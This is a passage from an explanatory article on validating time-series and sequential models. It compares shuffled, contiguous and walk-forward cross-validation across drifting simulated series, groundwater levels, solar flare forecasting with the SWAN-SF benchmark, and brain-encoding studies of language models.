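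The third process imitates monthly accidental deaths in the United States, and each value depends on values up to 12 months earlier. The models received only the last five values as inputs, so they lacked relevant lags. For the regression tree, the median shuffled estimate was 79 deaths a month below the later error, and the median contiguous estimate was 59 below. The estimates from tests in time order ranged from 21 below to 17 above. The method that deletes all neighbours, which did badly on the other two processes, ranked first here for the neural network.

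Both results are what the theory predicts when errors are correlated. But they don't clearly support it, because the tests in time order also came out too low for the neural network, by 32 to 112 deaths.

### Series that change over time

Uncorrelated errors do not make ordinary cross-validation reliable if the process itself changes. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, measured the effect by simulating autoregressive series whose parameters drift. Each series had 10,000 values, and the last 20% served as later data. The models used five lags, enough for every process in the study, so missing lags do not affect the results.

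The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the estimated error and the later error for linear regression over 1,000 series, in percentage points of unexplained variance. Walk-forward validation started with 40% of the available data and tested on ten successive blocks. The "rolling origin" version tested each time on all the remaining data instead of only the next block.

| Process | Shuffled 10-fold | Contiguous 10-fold | Walk-forward | Rolling origin | Last 10% |
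|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coefficients follow a cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Coefficients decline by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Average level jumps at random | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

Cross-validation was closest for the stationary series and for those that changed in a recurring cycle. When the coefficients changed permanently, the tests in time order were closer. A gap of five rows around the contiguous blocks made almost no difference for any process, as expected with blocks of 800 rows.

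Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model with one lag. Let a_train and a_test be the coefficient during the training and test periods, and m the number of training rows. Leaving out a small term for changes within the training period, the share of variance the model explains is

$$R^2 \approx a_{\text{test}}^2 - (a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{train}})^2 - \frac{1-a_{\text{train}}^2}{m}.$$

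The first term is the best score possible in the test period, the second is the loss from learning an outdated coefficient, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

Suppose the coefficient declines steadily from 0.80 to 0.72 over the series. A perfect model explains on average about 59% of the variance in the first 80% of the data and 53% in the last 20%. Cross-validation averages over the whole earlier period, so it gives about 59%. A test on the last tenth of that period gives about 55%, because the coefficient there is already close to its later value. The other two terms are much smaller, at most 0.6 percentage points for the outdated coefficient and about 0.01 points for the limited data. In this example, the contiguous split misestimates future performance because the series becomes harder to predict, and leakage contributes almost nothing to the error.

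The shuffled split's figure of 16.1 for series with a jumping level may partly be an artefact of the measure. Like R² for the icebreaker, the measure expresses errors relative to the variation within the test set, and a shuffled test set varies more than a contiguous block because it contains rows from every level.

The best choice also depends on how strong the drift is. Schnaubelt varied the decline of the coefficients and found that, up to a decline of 6% over the series, all methods except the last-block test gave about equally close estimates. Between 6% and 18%, walk-forward validation and the rolling-origin version gave the closest estimates, and beyond 18%, testing on the last 10% of the data did. But with a 10% decline and fewer than 2,000 observations, contiguous cross-validation did best, because small training sets then did more harm than the drift.

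### Share prices, public records and groundwater

We rarely know how a real series drifts. Schnaubelt ran the same comparison on shares in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2015, using 1,000 random samples of 250 shares over about five years each. The models predicted whether a share would beat the median share that day. For the random forest, the estimated error rate typically differed from the later error rate by 1.04 percentage points with shuffled cross-validation, 0.68 with contiguous, 0.59 with walk-forward and 0.53 with the rolling-origin version.

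All the methods overestimated accuracy on average, and the shuffled split overestimated it the most, by 0.89 points. That is a lot in this field, where models for such tasks typically reach about 54% accuracy, only four points better than guessing.

Cerqueira and colleagues assembled 53 real series, including water consumption, bicycle rentals, air quality and share prices, without sorting them by stationarity. Tests in time order generally ranked above cross-validation, but the differences were not statistically significant. For the regression tree, contiguous cross-validation ranked in the better half of the methods. Repeated holdout did consistently well. It picks several random dates and, for each one, trains on a fixed stretch before the date and tests on a stretch after it.

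For the regression tree, the median error estimate was 0.126 too low under a shuffled split and 0.015 too low under a contiguous one. These medians combine series measured in different units, so only their direction and rough order are informative. For ridge regression, which can't copy individual training rows, the medians under the two splits were nearly the same.

By 2020, Cerqueira and colleagues had expanded their later study from 62 real series to 174 and identified repeated holdout as the most accurate method for non-stationary series.

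Groundwater in northern Germany is an exception. In *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*, Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026) used weekly levels from 100 wells in Brandenburg between 1990 and 2020. Half of the series passed two statistical tests for stationarity. The models predicted the next level from 52 weeks of weather, without past groundwater levels. The table gives the median difference, in metres, between the estimated error and the later error, which was measured on the last 20% of each series.

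| Wells and model | Contiguous 5-fold | Repeated holdout | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, convolutional network | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stationary, LSTM | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Non-stationary, convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Non-stationary, LSTM | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Contiguous cross-validation came closest to the later error, or tied, in every row, probably because of the way the series changed. At one non-stationary well, the water stood high in the mid-1990s, fell until 2008 and then rose to its old level, where the model again predicted badly. The last block covered only the second high period, and its estimate of the later error was off by 0.19 metres. Contiguous cross-validation averaged over high and low periods and was off by 0.03 metres. This pattern resembles Schnaubelt's cyclical series much more than the declining ones, although a test may reject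 stationarity for both.

The experiment's design also favoured the contiguous split. That split tested on all 24 years of the earlier data, while each repeated holdout had only five test periods, all from the last 40% of those years.

Doll and colleagues did not try a shuffled split, and the 2018 result gives no reason to expect it to work here. The inputs do not include past levels, so anything the weather does not explain, such as pumping, persists from week to week in the model's errors. Neighbouring rows also share 51 of their 52 weeks of weather, so a flexible model could easily match a test row to its neighbours in the training set.

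### Forecasts several steps ahead

So far each model has predicted the next value. A direct forecast H steps ahead uses the value at t + H as the target for row t, with inputs from time t or earlier. Its error includes every shock from t + 1 to t + H, and the errors of neighbouring rows share all but one of these shocks. In the one-lag model above, two-step errors in successive rows have a correlation of a/(1 + a²), which is almost 0.5 for a = 0.9. Even a perfect model therefore violates the condition for shuffled k-fold when H is 2 or more.

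Tests in time order need a gap between the training and test data, as they do with return labels. Suppose the forecast horizon H is 3 and the forecaster makes the first test forecast at time 100, for time 103.

| Row | Target's date | Known at time 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 100 | yes |
| 98 | 101 | no |
| 99 | 102 | no |
| 100 (first test row) | 103 | to be predicted |

The analyst therefore has to delete rows 98 and 99 or, in general, the last H − 1 training rows. Gogas notes that these rows contain no test targets, so a check for targets in both sets would not reveal the mistake. With monthly data and a forecast one year ahead, the analyst loses 11 rows at each boundary.

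The 4Cast Lab application can delete these rows before the final test period and before every validation block, but the user must set how many. It also has a rolling evaluation, which needs no such setting because it refits the model at each forecast date using only rows whose targets are already known by then. Some forecasters instead train a one-step model and feed its predictions back in as inputs. Every training target is then one step ahead, so no rows need to be deleted, but a one-step cross-validation score does not measure how errors build up over several steps.

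### Pretrained forecasting models

A growing number of forecasters use pretrained models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, instead of training a model on their own series. These models have learned from huge collections of series in many fields and can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Testing them on series that were absent from the training collection is not enough if the collection covers the same dates.

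Related series share shocks. Bergmeir plots daily temperature in Paris, French electricity consumption and the French gas price from 2009 to 2012. A severe cold spell in February 2012 appears in all three, with sharp peaks in consumption and price. Bergmeir considers the price peak clearly unpredictable from earlier French gas prices. A pretrained model whose training data included electricity consumption or neighbouring gas markets for that month could have learned the peak from them. A good forecast of the French price for February 2012 would then show little about how the model will handle the next cold spell.

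A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a shock common to all series accounts for a share ρ of each one's variance, and the rest is independent. The average of N other series on the test date then explains a share

$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}$$

of the variance of the held-out series. With ρ = 0.3 and 100 series, this is 29%, all of it information that a forecaster could not have had beforehand. A model would need some way to tell which date it is looking at, either from a time stamp or from the characteristic shape of the preceding weeks, so 29% is a ceiling for what it could gain from the common shock.

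The remedy is to set one cut-off date for the whole collection, with every training value in every series coming from before that date and every test target from after it. Gogas applies the same rule to ordinary models trained on several countries or firms at once, using the last block of dates for all of them as the test set. For a pretrained model, the cut-off must also cover fine-tuning and any data the developer used to choose between versions. Outsiders often can't verify this. Public archives are a convenient source of both training data and test series, and a test set from 2018 is of little use for judging a model whose training data runs to 2025.

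A live benchmark avoids the need to know what is in the collection. The organisers ask for forecasts of values that do not exist yet, so no training set can contain the answers. They store the forecasts and score them once the values arrive. This takes time, and the test is narrow because after three months it has covered only one season of one year. Adding more series doesn't fully make up for this, because they all cover the same three months.

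## Solar flare prediction: partitions cut by date

Researchers who predict solar flares also cut many related series at common dates. A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. The strongest flares disrupt radio and radar on the sunlit side of the Earth almost at once, so several agencies issue daily forecasts. Major flares come from active regions, patches of strong magnetic field that usually contain sunspots. A satellite measures each region's field while the Sun's rotation carries the region across the visible side, and the forecaster estimates whether it will flare in the next day. Astronomers grade flares by peak X-ray brightness as A, B, C, M or X, where each class starts at ten times the brightness of the one before. Forecasters mostly try to predict M and X flares.

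Angryk and colleagues published SWAN-SF, a public benchmark, in *Scientific Data* in 2020. It contains magnetic measurements of 4,075 regions over about nine years. In *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues (2021) used it to measure how a random split affects a flare model's score.

Each window in the benchmark covers 12 hours, with one reading every 12 minutes, and a new window starts every hour. Each window's label is the class of the strongest flare in the 24 hours directly after it. Consecutive windows of the same region therefore share 11 of their 12 hours of readings and 23 of the 24 hours that determine their labels. This combines the overlapping readings of sensor windows with the overlapping labels of stock returns.

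The third of the benchmark's five partitions has these class counts:

| Strongest flare in the next 24 hours | Windows |
|---|---|
| X | 160 |
| M | 1,152 |
| C | 3,350 |
| B | 108 |
| A or none | 22,236 |

Of all 27,006 windows, 1,312 (about one in 21) precede an M or X flare. One flare can determine the label of 24 windows in a row, so as few as 55 flares could account for all 1,312. Flares also come in clusters. In October 2014, a single region produced six X-class flares in nine days.

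### Five periods with similar numbers of strong flares

The Sun's activity rises and falls over roughly 11 years. SWAN-SF covers cycle 24, which peaked in April 2014 and ended in December 2019. There were no X-class flares in 2016, 2018 or 2019, and all four in 2017 came from one region within five days. If Angryk and colleagues had cut the record into five periods of equal length, the last test period would have contained X-class flares from only one region.

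They instead chose boundaries that give each partition about the same number of M and X flares. Partition 2 runs from February 2012 to October 2013 and partition 4 from March 2014 to March 2015. That leaves only about five months for partition 3, close to the peak, while partition 5 lasts more than three years.

Equal event counts make the test periods about equally informative about the detection rate, the share of flaring windows that a model warns about. If P independent events have a true detection rate of r, the standard error of the estimate is

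$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{P}},$$

which does not depend on the number of quiet windows. The price is that the base rate, the share of windows that precede a strong flare, now differs between partitions. A long, quiet partition needs many more flare-free windows to collect the same number of flares. Partition 3 has 20 negative windows for each positive one, while Ahmadzadeh and colleagues give a ratio of about 60 to 1 for the benchmark.

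A boundary can also fall while a region is crossing the visible side, which takes about two weeks. Suppose the last training window of such a region starts at hour 0. Its readings end at hour 12 and its label covers hours 12 to 36. A test window from the same region shares readings with the training window if it starts before hour 12, and shares part of the label period if it starts before hour 24. The two windows have no time in common only if the test window starts at hour 36 or later. A cut by date alone does not create that gap, so the analyst has to delete the 35 windows in between or assign the whole region to one side. Deleting them removes only about 1% of even the shortest partition.

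A region changes slowly, so its windows can resemble each other even days apart. Assigning each whole region to one side of the split handles this better than a 35-hour gap. The same sunspot group can still fall on both sides, though, because some groups survive for months and reappear after a full rotation under a new number. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues also warn that the patches in the satellite data often contain several numbered regions, which the analyst has to sort out first.

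### A score for rare events

A model that never predicts a strong flare would be right for 95% of the windows in partition 3. Flare researchers therefore commonly use the true skill statistic (TSS), which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{TP}{P} - \frac{FP}{N}.$$

Here P and N are the numbers of positive and negative windows, and TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false warnings. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always warns, never warns or guesses at random scores 0.

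Two very different models can have the same TSS. An example by Ahmadzadeh and colleagues has 100 positive and 5,000 negative cases. Model A predicts 80 of the events with no false alarms, and model B predicts 90 with 500 false alarms. Both have a TSS of 0.8, although 85% of B's warnings are wrong. For this reason many papers also report the Heidke skill score (HSS), which measures the number of correct forecasts beyond those expected by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess. A's HSS is 0.887 and B's is 0.235.

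TSS also favours warning at very low probabilities. If a window has probability q of preceding a strong flare, a warning adds q/P to the expected detection rate and (1 − q)/N to the expected false-alarm rate. It raises TSS whenever

$$q > \frac{P}{P+N},$$

so the best threshold is the base rate. This is 4.9% in partition 3 and 1.6% at 60 to 1. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) criticises several common scores, among them balanced accuracy, for implying thresholds that are hard to justify in practice when events are rare. TSS is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the criticism applies to it as well.

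### Random windows against separate periods

Ahmadzadeh and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between two classes, to separate M and X flares from everything else. In the random design, they trained and tested it on different random windows from the same partition. In the other, they trained it on one partition and tested it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs. In both, they gave more weight to errors on the rare class.

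They also tried other treatments of the rare class across partitions, always changing only the training data. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Training and test data | Treatment of the rare class | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows, same partition | extra weight | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Different partitions | extra weight | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Different partitions | none | 0.18 ± 0.11 |
| Different partitions | discard most common-class windows | 0.61 ± 0.05 |
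| Different partitions | duplicate rare-class windows | 0.52 ± 0.07 |

The random split adds 0.32 to the score and makes it look more stable. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues mention two papers from 2017 with a TSS of about 0.9, while the best scores in other well-known studies were around 0.6. They suspect that very high scores can result simply from how researchers prepared the data.

They attribute the inflation to the hours of readings that neighbouring windows share. But in this experiment the classifier saw only the last reading of each magnetic measure in a window, and those readings are an hour apart in neighbouring windows, so none of the inputs overlapped. The near-copies must come from the slow change of the regions and from the overlapping labels, so a larger step that removed only the shared readings would not have solved the problem.

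The fall from 0.92 to 0.60 is also partly due to the difficulty of predicting a different phase of the solar cycle. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a third design that holds out whole regions within a partition.

The TSS of 0.60 is probably slightly higher than a live forecast would achieve. The team chose the classifier's settings once, by training on partitions 1 to 3 and checking on partitions 4 and 5, so every test partition had some influence on them. The rescaling of the inputs may also have used information from the test partition. When the team rescaled each pair of partitions by their joint minimum and maximum, TSS was again 0.60. When they rescaled each partition by its own extremes, it fell to 0.27. A real-time forecaster would know only the extremes in the training data, and the team did not test rescaling by those alone.

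The row with discarded windows indicates how much the data repeat. In partition 3, this treatment keeps 638 of the 27,006 windows, or 2.4%. The average score was as good as with all the windows and extra weights.

### Holding out whole regions

Campi, Benvenuto and colleagues (2019), in *Feature ranking of active region source properties in solar flare forecasting*, come closer to that third design. They used measurements from September 2012 to April 2016 and randomly divided the active regions 100 times, each time putting two thirds in the training set and the rest in the test set. Each experiment used one measurement per day, taken at a fixed hour. They then repeated the test after randomly mixing measurements from all regions and four daily hours.

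The table shows the results for flares of class M or above. Each range spans the averages for the four hours. Hybrid LASSO is a linear method that drops uninformative inputs and then sorts its outputs into two groups.

| Method | TSS, regions kept apart | TSS, mixed | HSS, regions kept apart | HSS, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid LASSO | 0.56–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.31 |
| Random forest | 0.48–0.53 | 0.71 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.39 |

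The random forest's TSS rose by about 0.2, but Campi and colleagues also changed how they turned its outputs into warnings. In the mixed version, they chose the threshold that maximises TSS. The random forest's threshold in the original version was higher than that, so part of the increase came from lowering the threshold rather than from leakage. The linear method's original threshold was already close to the best one for TSS, and its score rose by only about 0.07. Leakage should raise both TSS and HSS, whereas a lower threshold can raise TSS while reducing HSS. In the table, HSS did not rise clearly for either method.

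Less inflation than in SWAN-SF would make sense here, because even the mixed measurements of a region are six hours apart. The labels of neighbouring measurements therefore share 18 of their 24 hours, compared with 23 in SWAN-SF. But the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and inputs.

Splitting the data by region can also put two regions that are on the Sun on the same day on different sides of the split, so that the model trains on the same phase of the solar cycle that it is tested on. This is a fair test of predictions for a new region in a known period, but not of live forecasts.

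Published accounts disagree about which earlier studies kept regions apart. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues list Bobra and Couvidat (2015) and Florios and colleagues (2018) as examples that did, but Campi and colleagues write that both studies mixed measurements from the same regions. Manolis Georgoulis co-wrote both of these accounts and the 2018 study.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a model catches 80% of the events and raises false alarms for 20% of the quiet windows, for a TSS of 0.60. With partition 3's base rate, 17% of its warnings are correct. At 60 to 1, only 6% are, although the model and its TSS are the same. The formula for this share, called precision, is

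$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, r}{\pi\, r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where π is the base rate, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that a change in the base rate can reverse the ranking of two models by precision-based scores such as F1. Some researchers discard test cases until the base rate matches the one they expect in use. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because a smaller test set gives noisier estimates. They recommend estimating r and f from all the test data, then using the formula to calculate precision at any base rate.

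That works if only the proportions of the two classes change. In flare data, the makeup of the negative class also changes over the solar cycle. Windows that precede a C-class flare resemble those before an M-class flare and are hard to classify, while windows of inactive regions are easy. In partition 3, C-class windows make up 13% of the negatives. If a model gives false alarms for 60% of them and for 14% of the other negatives, its overall false-alarm rate is 20%. In a quieter period with only 5% C-class windows, the rate would be 16%. With recall fixed at 80%, TSS would rise from 0.60 to 0.64 without any improvement in the model. Differences in TSS between partitions therefore partly reflect how hard the negatives are to classify.

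### Few test periods

The 20 pairs of partitions contain only five test periods, each used four times. In half of the pairs, the training partition comes after the test partition. Walk-forward validation would give only four tests, on partitions 2 to 5.

Scores have a standard deviation of 0.09 across pairs, so if two teams each pick a pair at random, their scores will typically differ by about √2 × 0.09 = 0.13, even if they use the same model. A gain of 0.05 on one pair is therefore little evidence of progress unless the paper also tests the older model on that pair.

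More partitions would give more test periods, but each partition would have fewer strong flares. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues cite figures for solar cycle 23, in which about 10% of regions produced an M-class flare and fewer than 2% produced an X-class flare. At those rates, the 4,075 regions in SWAN-SF would include about 400 with M-class flares and at most 80 with X-class flares. Each of the five partitions would then have about 80 regions with M-class flares and at most 16 with X-class flares. With ten partitions, each would have at most eight regions with X-class flares. The true numbers are probably lower, because SWAN-SF covers cycle 24, which had fewer major flares.

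A short, quiet test period provides little evidence for comparing flare forecasts. For *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II*, Leka, Park and colleagues (2019) collected the daily forecasts that agencies and research groups had issued for 2016 and 2017. Only 26 of the 731 days had a flare of class M or above, and three had an X-class flare. The X-class flares on those three days all came from the same region in September 2017, and the team did not score the X-class forecasts.

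With 26 independent events, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.10 for a detection rate of 50%. Leka and colleagues estimated uncertainties of 0.05 to 0.17 for the various M-class scores. Most services performed about equally well within these uncertainties, and the ranking of services depended on the score used. The team notes that the uncertainties are probably too small, because one of its methods resampled single days even though a region can flare on several days in a row.

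The base rate also fell during the test period. The share of the preceding 120 days with a flare of class C or above was more than half at the start, but dropped below half before the end. The best threshold in training was therefore no longer the best in the test. Leka and colleagues refused to report the highest TSS each service could have reached, since a forecaster can't know the best threshold for a period before it is over. For some scores, they compared each service with a simple forecast that repeats the event rate of the past 120 days. This baseline follows the solar cycle without using future data.

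SWAN-SF covers only cycle 24, so even a test across its partitions does not show how a model would do in another cycle. Cycle 25 began in December 2019, and by December 2025 it had averaged 31% more sunspots per day than cycle 24 had at the same stage. A model trained on all five partitions could now be tested on those six years, which all come after the training data. They include many strong flares but still cover only one new cycle.

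## Predicting brain activity from language models: shuffled against contiguous splits

Some flare researchers keep each active region on one side of a split because its successive measurements are so alike. Brain recordings made during reading need the same care, since neighbouring samples come from the same passage of text and the signal changes slowly. Neuroscientists use such recordings to study whether large language models process language as people do. One of the field's best-known results came from shuffled splits. A later team found that, under those splits, a baseline with no access to the text scores as well as the best language model.

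A neural encoding study works as follows:

1. Participants read or listen to a text while a scanner, or electrodes on the surface of the brain, record their brain activity.
2. The researchers feed the same text to a language model and save its activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes for each word.
3. They combine the activations of all the words that belong to one brain sample, such as a sentence.
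4. For each recorded location in the brain, they fit a linear regression that predicts the response from one layer's activations.
5. They predict the held-out responses and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. The average correlation over locations and participants is the layer's brain score, and the best layer's score usually stands for the whole model.

### The 2021 result

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, scored 43 models in this way on three datasets. They divided each correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with such noisy recordings. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text, did best overall. It reached almost 100% of the ceiling on two datasets and 32% on the third. (The ceilings are low. The highest of the three is a correlation of 0.32,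 so even a perfect score there means explaining about 10% of the variance.)

Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how the brain comprehends language, and that the models' architecture contributes to their match with the brain.

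Each of their five rounds held out a different 20% of the stimuli. According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), they assigned sentences to rounds individually, without regard to passages. If a passage has four sentences, the chance that the other three all land in the same test set as the first is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. About 99% of test sentences therefore had a sentence from the same passage in the training set. Readers could easily miss such shuffling, because only one of the eight studies that Hadidi and colleagues identified as using shuffled splits clearly said so.

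### A baseline that contains only time

Hadidi and colleagues went back to the same three datasets:

| Dataset | Participants | Task and recording | Samples | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 10 | read short passages, one sentence at a time, in an fMRI scanner | 627 sentences | 13,553 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) |
| Fedorenko2016 | 5 | read 52 sentences, one word at a time, with electrodes on the brain | 416 words | 97 electrodes |
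| Blank2014 | 5 | listened to 8 stories in an fMRI scanner | 1,317 scans | 60 brain regions |

They then built a baseline that contains no information about the text except which samples were close in time. It starts by giving each of the n samples its own column, with a 1 for that sample and a 0 for all the others. A Gaussian filter then spreads each 1 over neighbouring samples, but only within the same passage, sentence or story. For two passages of four sentences and a filter one sentence wide, some of the rows look roughly like this before scaling:

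```
              columns of passage A     columns of passage B
sentence A1   1.00  0.61  0.14  0.01   0     0     0     0
sentence A2   0.61  1.00  0.61  0.14   0     0     0     0
sentence A3   0.14  0.61  1.00  0.61   0     0     0     0
sentence B1   0     0     0     0      1.00  0.61  0.14  0.01
```

Suppose a shuffled split holds out A2 and trains on A1 and A3. A2's features overlap with those of its neighbours, so the regression predicts a response similar to theirs. If a split instead holds out all of passage A, the first four columns are zero in every training row, so the regression can learn nothing about them. It predicts the same value for every sentence in the passage, which gives a score of zero.

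Under shuffled splits, the baseline's average score was about equal to or higher than GPT2-XL's on all three datasets. This held for three ways of combining activations over words. It also held for ordinary least squares, which Schrimpf and colleagues had used, and for ridge regression, which is much better suited to a model with 1,600 activations per layer and only a few hundred samples. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 filter widths for the baseline to keep the comparison fair, since GPT2-XL has 48 layers to choose from.

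Two models can score equally well by predicting different parts of the signal, so the team also measured the overlap. In terms of R² on held-out data, the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the baseline also explains is

$$\Omega = 1-\frac{\max\!\big(R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{time}},\,0\big)}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}.$$

Here R²_both comes from a regression on both sets of features, or from GPT2-XL alone if that does better. If GPT2-XL explains 8% of the variance, the baseline 10% and the two together 11%, then GPT2-XL adds one percentage point to the baseline, and Ω is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%.

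| Dataset | Ω under shuffled splits | Locations where GPT2-XL adds significantly to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | over 80% | about 20% |
| Fedorenko2016 | over 50% | about 30% |
| Blank2014 | nearly 100% | none |

The values in the last column are probably too high, because the test behind them treats each sample's error as independent. Hadidi and colleagues note that the errors of consecutive samples are correlated, which produces too many significant results. Ω also becomes unstable when GPT2-XL explains almost nothing, as on Blank2014. The first version of the critique, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), gave separate values of 81.5% and 62.7% for the two experiments in Pereira2018.

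Even when Ω is high, GPT2-XL's score may not come from timing alone. Sentences in the same passage share a subject, so some of the variance that the baseline explains may reflect their meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that these datasets cannot separate the effects of timing and meaning. A shuffled score on them is therefore not evidence that a model represents language as the brain does.

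Some of the dependence in Blank2014 comes from how researchers prepared the data. They filtered the signals to keep only frequencies between f₁ = 0.008 and f₂ = 0.09 Hz. An ideal filter of this kind turns even pure white noise into a series whose autocorrelation at a distance of τ seconds is

$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{\sin(2\pi f_2\tau)-\sin(2\pi f_1\tau)}{2\pi (f_2-f_1)\tau}.$$

With one scan every 2 seconds, successive scans would have a correlation of 0.78 even if the data contained no brain activity.

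### What changed under contiguous splits

For the contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues kept each passage, sentence or story whole. The passages in each Pereira2018 experiment cover 24 topics. Every test set contained 12 passages, each on a different topic, so the training set always included other passages on the same topics. This largely answers the main argument for shuffling, which is that it trains the regression on a wider range of meanings.

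The baseline necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above the baseline on all three datasets, so its activations predict some brain activity that closeness in time does not explain.

The small number of participants limits these comparisons. The team used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models across participants. With five participants, its exact p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or 0.031, and a single participant with a difference in the opposite direction raises it above 0.05. On the two smaller datasets, GPT2-XL didn't significantly beat the baseline under shuffled splits, but this is weak evidence that it predicts no better. The baseline's equal or higher average is more informative.

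The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored highest at predicting brain activity. The table gives the correlation between the 48 layers' scores under shuffled splits and their scores under contiguous splits, for each way of combining activations.

| Dataset | Last word fragment only | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
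| Blank2014 | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

On Pereira2018, the early and late layers did best under shuffled splits and the middle layers did best under contiguous ones. The ranking also reversed on Blank2014 for two of the three methods, but stayed roughly the same on Fedorenko2016. Researchers who pick the best layer and then interpret what it represents could therefore analyse the wrong part of the model. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that layers score well under shuffled splits when their activations are similar within a passage and unrelated between passages, as in the baseline.

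Schrimpf and colleagues found that unidirectional transformers such as GPT2, which use only the preceding words, predict brain responses better than bidirectional ones, which use the words on both sides. When Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits and the best way of combining activations for each model, they found no consistent advantage for unidirectional models on any dataset.

The advantage of unidirectional models depends on how the team summarized a sentence's activations as well as on the split. On Pereira2018, even with contiguous splits, unidirectional models did significantly better in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons when the team used only the activations of a sentence's last word fragment. With the mean or the sum, the figure was below 10%. Using only the last position suits unidirectional models because it is the only one where they have access to the whole sentence. Shuffling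 raised the share of significant comparisons whichever method the team used.

The correlation between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity also depended on the split. Among models that take context into account, it was significant in 6 of 12 cases under shuffled splits, but not on any dataset under contiguous splits with the best method for each model. A correlation remained when the team added two static word embeddings, older models that represent a word in the same way in every sentence, but it arose because those two models are poor at both tasks.

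Contiguous splits do not remove every confound. In all three datasets, responses also depend on a sample's position in its passage, sentence or story. For example, the fMRI signal drifts at the start of a story, whatever the story is about. This pattern recurs in each story, so a regression can learn it from the training stories and apply it to the held-out one.

Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and the number of words per sample. Under contiguous splits, it accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained on Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% on Blank2014. On Pereira2018, it accounted for over 85% once they added a static word embedding. When GPT2-XL had random weights, position and word count alone accounted for more than 98% of what the model explained on every dataset, which undermines the 2021 argument about architecture.

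### Nastase's review

In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (June 2025), Nastase responded to an earlier version of the critique, calling it "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological errors but fearing that readers would apply it to the whole field. Nastase checked papers from several leading groups and found that they had used contiguous splits or entirely separate test stories. Nastase admitted choosing papers that were already familiar, and had co-written some of them.

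The second objection was that a finding can fail to hold on these three datasets and still be true. Other researchers had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. The 2021 datasets are small, and two of them use short, artificial texts that may contain little information a language model can use.

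Nastase also found a leak in the critique. Before splitting the data, the team had standardised all the model features by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the means and standard deviations depended partly on the test set. They should be computed from each fold's training set alone, as in the order of operations that Shamim and colleagues set out for machine sensors.

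The damage was probably tiny here. The team scaled only the features, not the brain responses, so no test response reached the regression. A shift in a feature's mean only changes the intercept, and a slightly different standard deviation only changes how strongly ridge regression penalises that feature. Preparation steps that use the test responses are far more harmful, as with Gogas's choice of inputs from pure noise. But calculating the scaling separately for each fold takes almost no extra work, and the analyst then doesn't have to work out which leaks are harmless.

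The published version of April 2026 addresses most of these points. Hadidi and colleagues now scale the features with training data only. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and write that the evidence elsewhere on next-word prediction is mixed but leans positive. They also reviewed 28 language encoding studies on other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits. The title is more cautious too, with spurious alignment that "can emerge" from such methods instead of the preprint's illusions that "emerge".

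They did not repeat the analysis on larger datasets or outside the brain's language areas. The paper lists both as limitations, so it is still unknown whether position and word count explain as much in long, engaging stories.

### Trimmed folds

Longer stories show the same inflation from shuffling. In *LITcoder*, which describes a software library for encoding studies, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared three kinds of folds on fMRI recordings of 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 who heard *The Little Prince* in English. Scores were substantially higher with shuffled folds than with contiguous ones, and lowest with trimmed folds, which are contiguous folds without the samples at their edges.

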